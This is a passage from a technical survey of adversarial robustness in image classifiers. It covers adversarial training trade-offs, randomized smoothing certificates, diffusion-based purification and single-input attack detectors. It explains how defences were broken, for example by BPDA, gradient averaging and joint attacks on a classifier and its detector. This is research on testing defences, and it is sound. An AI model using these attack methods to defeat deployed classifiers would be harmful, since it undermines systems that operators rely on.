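In later work, Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model's internal representations as well as the images it generates. During training, they add a loss term that encourages the classifier's representation of an attacked image, after a learned conversion, to resemble the diffusion model's representation of that image. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The classifier does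 not need the diffusion model after training, so classification takes no more computation than before.

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. On ImageNet, where the standard perturbation budget is only 4/255, the best accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists is 62.12%.

### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using ten attack steps per image makes a training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Replacing PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method reduces the computation, but training can fail abruptly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way at a perturbation budget of 12/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.23% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The network had learned to defeat the one-step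 attack, which is much easier than becoming robust. Two modified one-step methods avoided this failure, with robust accuracies of 30% to 32%.

The loss of clean accuracy has a different cause, which can be seen in a linear classifier. Suppose that one pixel value is on average 0.02 higher in images of the correct class. A positive weight w on that value adds an average of 0.02w to the score of a clean image, so the weight helps. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower the score by 0.031w, for a net loss of 0.011w. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero. A model can classify clean images well by combining thousands of such weak clues, but a robust model cannot rely on them. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that also found the trade-off to be inherent rather than a sign of poor training.

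The measured loss of accuracy depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. The top network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network on the same page. This loss looks small, but the undefended network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. Bunzel puts the best standard result on CIFAR-10 at 99.50%. Compared with that result, the robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on clean inputs (6.3% instead of 0.5%).

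Bunzel also compared robust models with standard ones of the same architecture, because neither comparison isolates adversarial training. Where an exact match existed, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many old models, and the standard accuracies come from published sources, not new tests under the same conditions. The loss has also shrunk, as the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024.

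Trainers can choose where to sit on this trade-off. TRADES, a loss function from 2019 that most recent leaders use, has two parts:

L(x, y) + β · (difference between the model's outputs for x and for x′)

The first part rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises the model if an attack can change its output, whatever the label. A larger β gives more weight to stability. In Wu and colleagues' tests, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%, so a larger β can reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

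The most serious limitation of adversarial training in practice is that the model learns to resist the kind of perturbation it trained on and may not resist others. For example, a model trained under an L∞ budget of 8/255 may face an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5. The attacker can change 254 values by 8/255 each, which the training covers, or change four values by 0.25 each. The larger changes are about eight times the training limit, so the min-max objective did not train the model to withstand them.

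*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under three different norms and reports that this exposes failures that a single-norm test misses. Some of its budgets were also far larger than the one used in training, so failures at those budgets may not be due to the change of norm. Other changes to an image are hard to describe with any norm. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting hue and saturation without changing brightness cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below the 10% expected from guessing. A trainer can add such changes to the inner attack, but has to anticipate them and run another search at every training step.

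Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason why models remain so vulnerable. They began with random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. By repeating this, they sampled the set of all images that the network confidently calls a cat. In an undefended network, that set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to the image is enough to make the network call it a cat.

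Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, but even the most robust remained far from the photographs. The evidence is a correlation supported by a simplified mathematical model, and it doesn't show how to train a network with a smaller set. Still, the finding makes it less surprising that adversarial training, which only corrects the network close to its training images, leaves so much of the space untouched.

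### Randomized smoothing

Every robust accuracy in the table above could fall if someone found a better attack. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave a firm mathematical basis in 2019, provides a guarantee that no attack can break. It builds a new classifier, g, from any existing classifier, f, called the base classifier. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy input, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the label that f produced most often.

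Suppose that f returns class A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and that no other class has a share above p_B, which is smaller than p_A. Then g returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of draws. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

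R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.64

The proof bounds how much an attacker can change each class's share by moving the image a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, and since the cloud is wide compared with r, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares can't change much. The worst case for the defender is a base classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. The share of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the share of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other shape of boundary is worse.

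In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower A's share from 90% to no less than 61% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to no more than 39%, so A still wins. At a distance of about 0.64, both shares could reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there. Beyond it, g may or may not change its answer.

This argument does not depend on how f works, so the base classifier can be a network of any size, which gives smoothing an advantage over formal verification of the network itself. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the parameters or has studied the defence, because the theorem covers every change shorter than R.

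### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, even if the label is wrong. If g classifies a truck as a ship, the certificate can guarantee that wrong label out to a radius of 0.64. Testers therefore report certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that g labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

The operator doesn't know p_A and has to estimate it from samples, which leaves a small chance of a false certificate. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% chance and f returns A for all 1,000 noisy copies. The operator can then conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be 1.91. The number of samples therefore limits the radius even when f always returns A, and each certificate takes thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary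 classification. If the samples show no clear winner, g has to abstain.

More noise makes a larger radius possible but also obscures the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and its total length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example. Practitioners usually train the base classifier on noisy images so that it can classify them, but it still loses fine detail that an ordinary classifier would use.

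A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes when they are spread across the whole image. It allows a single pixel value to change by 163 of 255 levels, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values, each can change by only about 3/255, well short of the 8/255 used on RobustBench. On an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, each can change by less than half of one level. The certificate guarantees nothing for changes larger than 0.64, which usually include rotating the image, covering part of it with a sticker or changing the lighting.

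Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often make classification much slower or do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained networks. RobustBench includes one certified CIFAR-10 network, which relies on formal verification rather than smoothing. Its accuracy is 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its correct answers are proven robust for 32.24% of images. Its true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 32.24% and 32.64%, a narrower range than is known for any adversarially trained network near the top of the list. But the leading network scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, so a new attack would have to defeat more than half of the images that network still classifies correctly before the certified network became the more robust of the two.

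## Cleaning inputs with diffusion models

Unlike adversarial training, an input transformation leaves the classifier f unchanged. It applies a function g to the input first, so that the system returns f(g(x)). If g removes the adversarial perturbation but keeps the content of the image, an ordinary classifier should give the right label. An operator can add g to a model already in use without retraining it or guessing which norm the attacker will choose. Randomized smoothing also alters the input before classifying it, but it comes with a guarantee that the methods below lack.

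### Compression, denoising and obfuscated gradients

The simplest transformations compress the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value less precisely. A detector called feature squeezing uses the same kind of compression to detect attacks. Suppose that g rounds every value down to a multiple of 32. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 108, both round to 96, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a value from 124 to 132, the rounded value goes from 96 to 128, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 32. With a budget of 8, an attacker can do this to nearly half of the 256 possible values.

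PGD has trouble exploiting those steps. Rounding is flat between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack gets no direction to move in. This is the problem of obfuscated gradients again, as in k-Winners Take All. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term for defences whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, and found three causes:

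- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, in which the product of many derivatives ends up close to zero or enormous.

For shattered gradients they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation g on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. Since g(x) should look much like x, the attacker can often use the identity function as the replacement. For random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

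Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed, but had not proved, white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partially. One of the six was a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and two denoising methods. Its strongest version kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its designers' tests, but fell to 0% under the new attacks. The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training.

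PixelDefend, another of the nine, is a forerunner of the diffusion methods. It uses a generative model, which learns what real images look like, to move each input towards a more probable image. Its designers thought that attacking the whole system end to end was impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partially broken, replaces the input with a similar image from a generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, so making an input look realistic does not necessarily make it safe.

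### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models produce much better images than those earlier generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure, which processes an image in three steps:

1. Add a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the suspect image.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level back to zero, removing a little noise at each step.
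3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Image generation starts from pure noise, at time t = 1. DiffPure starts from a much earlier time t*, when the image is still recognisable:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

Here x_a is the suspect image, z is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never become more different as the noise increases. At t* = 1 both are practically pure noise. Denoising then moves the image towards the photographs the diffusion model was trained on, which contain no adversarial perturbations.

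The theorem does not establish how close the two distributions are at the small values of t* that DiffPure uses. With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 gives an α of about 0.90. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use for pixel values, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the largest change to a single value that a budget of 8/255 allows. This noise masks a change to any one value, but not the overall pattern of changes. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the perturbation is still about ten times as long as the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the perturbation. The denoising therefore has to remove much of the perturbation.

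A larger t* hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. If the noise obscures whether a small animal is a cat or a dog, the diffusion model will fill in a plausible animal, which may be the wrong one. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while robust accuracy under BPDA rose from 77.43% to 81.40%. At still higher noise levels, robust accuracy fell too.

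The main test of DiffPure used AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knew the defence, computed gradients through the whole system and averaged them over 20 random draws. DiffPure kept a robust accuracy of 70.64%, more than five percentage points above the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison. It also seemed to solve the problem of unfamiliar perturbations. In a separate comparison, DiffPure scored 70.9% under an L2 attack and 55.0% under one that slightly distorts the image's geometry, against 19.2% and 4.8% for a network trained only on L∞ attacks.

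### Better gradients, lower accuracy

The weak point of these tests was how they computed the gradient. To differentiate through DiffPure, an attacker has to work back through every denoising step, and the ordinary method stores every step's intermediate results. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. Nie and colleagues had avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. The method is exact in theory, but a numerical solver only approximates the solution, and the errors can misdirect the attack.

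Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. It only approximates the purifier under attack, but its gradients made the same PGD attack much more effective, reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using adjoint gradients.

Later testers obtained exact gradients by checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image and the noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) both use this method. Du and colleagues found that it kept memory use constant and roughly doubled the running time. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Every attack averaged its gradients over random draws.

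| Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skipped | 81.40% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD | Shortened purifier | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD | Exact | 45.83% | *ADBM* |
| PGD | Exact | 41.76% | Du and colleagues |

Each test used about 500 images, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly two points, so the last three rows do not differ by much. The fall from 70.64% is far too large to be chance. After it, DiffPure is about as robust as Madry and colleagues' 2017 network, which scores 44.04% on RobustBench, although DiffPure's clean accuracy is higher.

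BPDA and AutoAttack are both poor tests of this defence. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that BPDA assumes purification brings an adversarial image close to the clean one. DiffPure changes much of the fine detail, so computing the gradient as if it left the image unchanged gives a bad result. AutoAttack usually finds more adversarial examples than plain PGD, but it found fewer against DiffPure, even with the same gradients. Lee and Kim caution that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences.

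### What randomness hid

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and classified each result after a single purification. Robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. When they purified each attacked image 50 times and combined the outputs, the range narrowed to 55.00%–58.33%.

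Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a tester stops as soon as one run gives the wrong label, a chance error counts as a successful attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness, and reported cutting DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran that attack with their own validation procedure, using 50 purifications per image, and measured an accuracy of 61.57%.

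Nie and colleagues found that removing the randomness from DiffPure's denoising steps lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%, and suggested that randomness made the system more robust. *ADBM* makes a similar comparison with exact gradients and finds only a small difference, 45.83% with random denoising and 41.21% without. The two tests used different samplers, but most of the original 31-point advantage probably arose because random gradients made the attack less effective.

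Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. One runs 1,500 steps of an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is. It kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% under Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% at a budget of 4/255, compared with the 40.93% Nie and colleagues had reported for the same classifier architecture. The 22% figure comes from only 100 images, so it could easily be off by several points.

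Nie and colleagues reported that combining purification with adversarial training improved robust accuracy, but Lee and Kim found the reverse with their stronger attack. An adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front of it, and 52.97% when they doubled the number of noising steps. Athalye and colleagues had also found that PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained classifier. On this evidence, I would not put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network.

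### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent robust accuracy from a test with exact gradients. It uses a model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations disrupt the relationships the model finds between patches, which makes the reconstruction worse. The defence adjusts the image in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, then classifies it. Fine-tuning the reconstruction model with a classification loss raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.57% to 62.13%.

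Their attacker knew the defence and ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random draws. In the same comparison, the purifier from *ADBM* scored 47.70% and ADDT, published in 2025, scored 55.76%. This looks like real progress over DiffPure, but the designers ran the tests themselves, and the method's use of gradient signs needs checking. Each adjustment to the image uses only the sign of a gradient, and the exact derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. Exact gradients may therefore give an attack very little information about how the adjustments respond to the input, which is the shattered gradients problem again. An attack that computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the sign would be a better test.

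Dou and colleagues switched to AutoAttack to compare their purifier with adversarial training. The purifier scored 75.83%, and the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 63.35%. But they also say that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, so the purifier's 62.13% under PGD is the safer figure. That is below the 67.31% that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The purifier also took about 30 seconds to process 32 small images.

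*TARO* (2026) reports 88.56% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, nearly 15 points above the leading network on RobustBench. The attacker knew the defence and targeted the purifier and classifier together, but ran only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% against an attacker who also knew the defence but relied on BPDA. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA but 41.76% when the attack used exact gradients. Neither new result is good evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with a stronger attack.

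### Attacking an input again to recover its label

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the original label without restoring the image. Many attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they leave the image just across the boundary from its true class, and a second attack may push it back. Once a detector has flagged an image, the method uses the gradient to move the image in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label, repeats this until the label changes, and returns the new label.

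Suppose a classifier gives an altered stop sign 51% for "speed limit" and 48% for "stop". A second attack that lowers the top score will almost certainly restore "stop". If the scores are 98% for "speed limit", 1.5% for "give way" and 0.5% for "stop", the second attack may well end at "give way". Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with black-box attacks that leave an image far from the boundary, and with targeted attacks that force it into an unlikely class. They still report consistent results on images and speech across up to seven attack methods, and these results were more stable than those from input transformations.

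The method needs no training, but it depends heavily on the detector because it treats every image it receives as adversarial. If the detector flags a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the second attack continues until the label is wrong.

Some of the attackers in these tests had full access to the classifier. Morimoto and colleagues do not list among their aims testing an attacker who also knows that a second attack will follow. Such an attacker could keep altering the input after the label first changes, until the nearest other class is no longer the true one. PGD already tends to push inputs past the decision boundary, because it does not stop at the first wrong label.

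## Detectors that judge one input at a time

A detector checks each input and either flags it or lets the classifier's label stand. An operator can add one without retraining the classifier. Most published detectors judge each input on its own, whereas stateful detectors compare each new query with earlier ones. A single-input detector relies on some measurable difference between altered and ordinary inputs, so it stops working once an attacker learns to remove that difference.

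### Four signals of an altered input

Before a network produces its class scores, it turns the image into lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Write h(x) for the activations of the last layer before the scores. Images of the same class tend to have similar activations. In 2017 Reuben Feinman and colleagues therefore proposed flagging an image whose activations lie far from those of the class that the classifier gave it. If that class is t, their detector computes

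density(x) = average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where s runs over the training images of class t, and σ sets how quickly the influence of each one fades with distance. A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the average, and one at distance 3σ contributes about 0.0001. The detector flags x if the density falls below a threshold.

Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) summarised each class c by its mean activations μ_c and used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the activations normally vary. Its square is

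M(x, c) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. The detector flags x if even the nearest class is far away. Suppose there are two activations, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. An input that is 1 above the mean on both has a squared distance of about 1.05. An input that is 1 above on one and 1 below on the other has a squared distance of 20, although neither value is unusual by itself. A simpler version, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, ignores correlations and gives both inputs a score of 2.

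Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units. Their detector keeps dropout on when the network classifies an image, runs the network many times, and measures how much its class probabilities F(x) vary:

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The idea is that turning off different units may change the label of an adversarial image but not that of an ordinary one.

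Feature squeezing, from Weilin Xu and colleagues, compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, such as ones with fewer possible values per pixel or some blurring. If an attack depends on fine detail, squeezing should change the output. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the original and those for a squeezed copy. An image that goes from 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" to 20% "cat" and 80% "dog" scores 1.4 out of a possible 2.

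An attacker who knows the detector can compute all four scores too, and can usually find a gradient that improves them.

### Carlini and Wagner's tests of ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' proposals. They considered an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it including its parameters, and one who knows how it works but not its parameters. In each case they used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that makes the model predict a chosen wrong label. If a detector makes attacks harder, this attack either fails or needs a larger change.

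The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had claimed even when the attacker was unaware of them. For example, a detector that read the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of attacks by simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

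Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image using directions ordered by how much the dataset varies along them. It worked on MNIST because adversarial digits differed from ordinary ones in the directions with almost no variation. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the images' borders, a feature of the dataset that has little to do with adversarial examples. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels at the edge are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had made some of them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

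Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and its detector together by treating them as a single network with an extra class for "adversarial". The score of the extra class is (D + 1) times the highest ordinary score, where D is the detector's output and is positive when the detector flags the input. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.3, the extra class scores 13, so the combined network labels the input adversarial. If the attack lowers D to −0.3, the extra class scores only 7 and the network chooses the ordinary class. An existing attack on classifiers can then search for an image that the combined network assigns to the wrong ordinary class, and any image it finds will also pass the detector.

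The informed attack succeeded every time against two detectors that had caught at least 98% of MNIST attacks designed without knowledge of them. The table gives the average L2 size of the change it needed.

| Detector | Images | Attack on classifier alone | Attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
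| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of activations | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

Attackers could also fool the detector without knowing its parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the first detector on half of the MNIST training data, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting images on a version trained on the other half. The attack worked 98% of the time with a mean change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a detector.

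The density detector did best on MNIST. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it with a penalty for low density. The changes were large enough for people to begin to notice. But on CIFAR-10, the detector failed against the unaware attacker, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

The dropout detector caught 75% of unaware attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, and it still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner attacked it through a combined network. They traced their attack's failure to U, which depends on the network's probabilities. These can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight in the loss could balance evading the detector against keeping the change small. They abandoned the combined network for this detector and built a different loss, and they report defeating all ten detectors. A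 designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have published a 60% detection rate against an informed attacker in good faith.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. None forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, lists as one lesson of the study that randomisation can increase the size of the change an attack needs, which fits the dropout result.

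Feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis detector were not among the ten. According to the same review, Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing in 2018 with a stronger attack. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked a diagonal Mahalanobis detector directly on three image datasets, and 97% to 100% of their successful adversarial examples got past it. The full version of the detector uses more information and might do somewhat better, but an attacker can differentiate its score just as easily.

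### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

These failures don't rule out a better signal, but there is a more general reason for doubt. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any robust detector can, in principle, be turned into a robust classifier for changes half as large.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image x with true label y, at distance ε, if it labels x itself as y and, for every other input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. (A detector that rejects everything fails the first condition.) Given such a detector, the new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ as follows:

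1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x to x̂ by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label x̂ as y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

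If the detector rejects x̂, the search has at least one input to find. The original image x is within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so its label for x′ must also be y. The new classifier is therefore correct for any accepted input it finds, and step 3 never happens for such an image.

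The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's at ε. For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 yields a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each of 3,072 pixel values, or up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient can guide the search, but in a neural network, following it is not guaranteed to lead to an accepted input, even though one exists. If the search fails, the classifier can only guess.

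Tramèr meant the result as a check on published claims. If a detector's claimed accuracy implies a classifier far better than any known, either the claim is wrong or the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough. The implied classifier would be impractically slow, though, and such a classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr argues that it probably isn't, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but they make errors on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later gained robustness with more computation, but they used it to train on far more images, which the search does not provide.

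He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only detection and false-positive rates, so he calculated a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. The table shows the check applied to the signals described above.

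| Detector | Claimed setting (ε) | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art, though none of their designers had claimed such an advance. One of the largest gaps was for a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues, which implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the best classifier had 30%. Another paper claimed to detect most attacks on MNIST within an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one with the other.

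The main explanation is that most designers had tested a few fixed attacks and assumed the result held for all attacks. The two detectors that passed the check made more modest claims, which may also be wrong. Classifiers have improved since 2021, so some of the smaller gaps may have closed, but that would not make up for testing with weak attacks.

The proof does not rule out some benefit from detection. Tramèr also showed the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. This detector rejects an input x̂ if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. To get past the detector, an attacker would need the classifier to give every point in that region the same wrong label. This fails because the midpoint between x̂ and the original input x is within ε/2 of both, so the robust classifier labels it correctly.

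The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the perturbation budget a defence can withstand. Defences with mathematical guarantees show the same ratio. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately designed certified detector, fast enough to run, reached 37% at 8/255. The larger budget is useful if rejecting an input does little harm, but the slow detector in the proof also rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary.

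The argument requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Stickers and patches are usually measured by the size of the block of pixels they cover, which does not obey it, so the theorem leaves open whether patches are easier to detect than to classify correctly.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can raise too many false alarms to be useful, even if no attacker tries to evade it. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 clean inputs, so only 0.94% of the flagged inputs are attacks.

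In general, if a share p of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Reducing false positives matters far more here than improving the detection rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks would barely rise, to 0.99%. For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the detector could flag only 95 clean inputs, or about one in 10,500.

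Whether the operator can tolerate 9,999 false alarms depends on how flagged inputs are handled. If a clerk spends one minute on each, checking them all takes 168 hours. If the service asks the user to take another photograph, the false alarms may be acceptable. The high proportion of false alarms among flagged inputs depends on attacks being rare. If 10,000 of the million inputs were attacks, 49% of the flagged inputs would be attacks.

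Tests often use similar numbers of clean and adversarial images, which hides the problem. With 1,000 of each, the same detector would flag 950 attacks and 10 clean images, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. The 2019 review repeats Carlini and Wagner's advice to report both true-positive and false-positive rates, which lets operators redo the calculation for the share of attacks they expect.

### Three detectors from 2026

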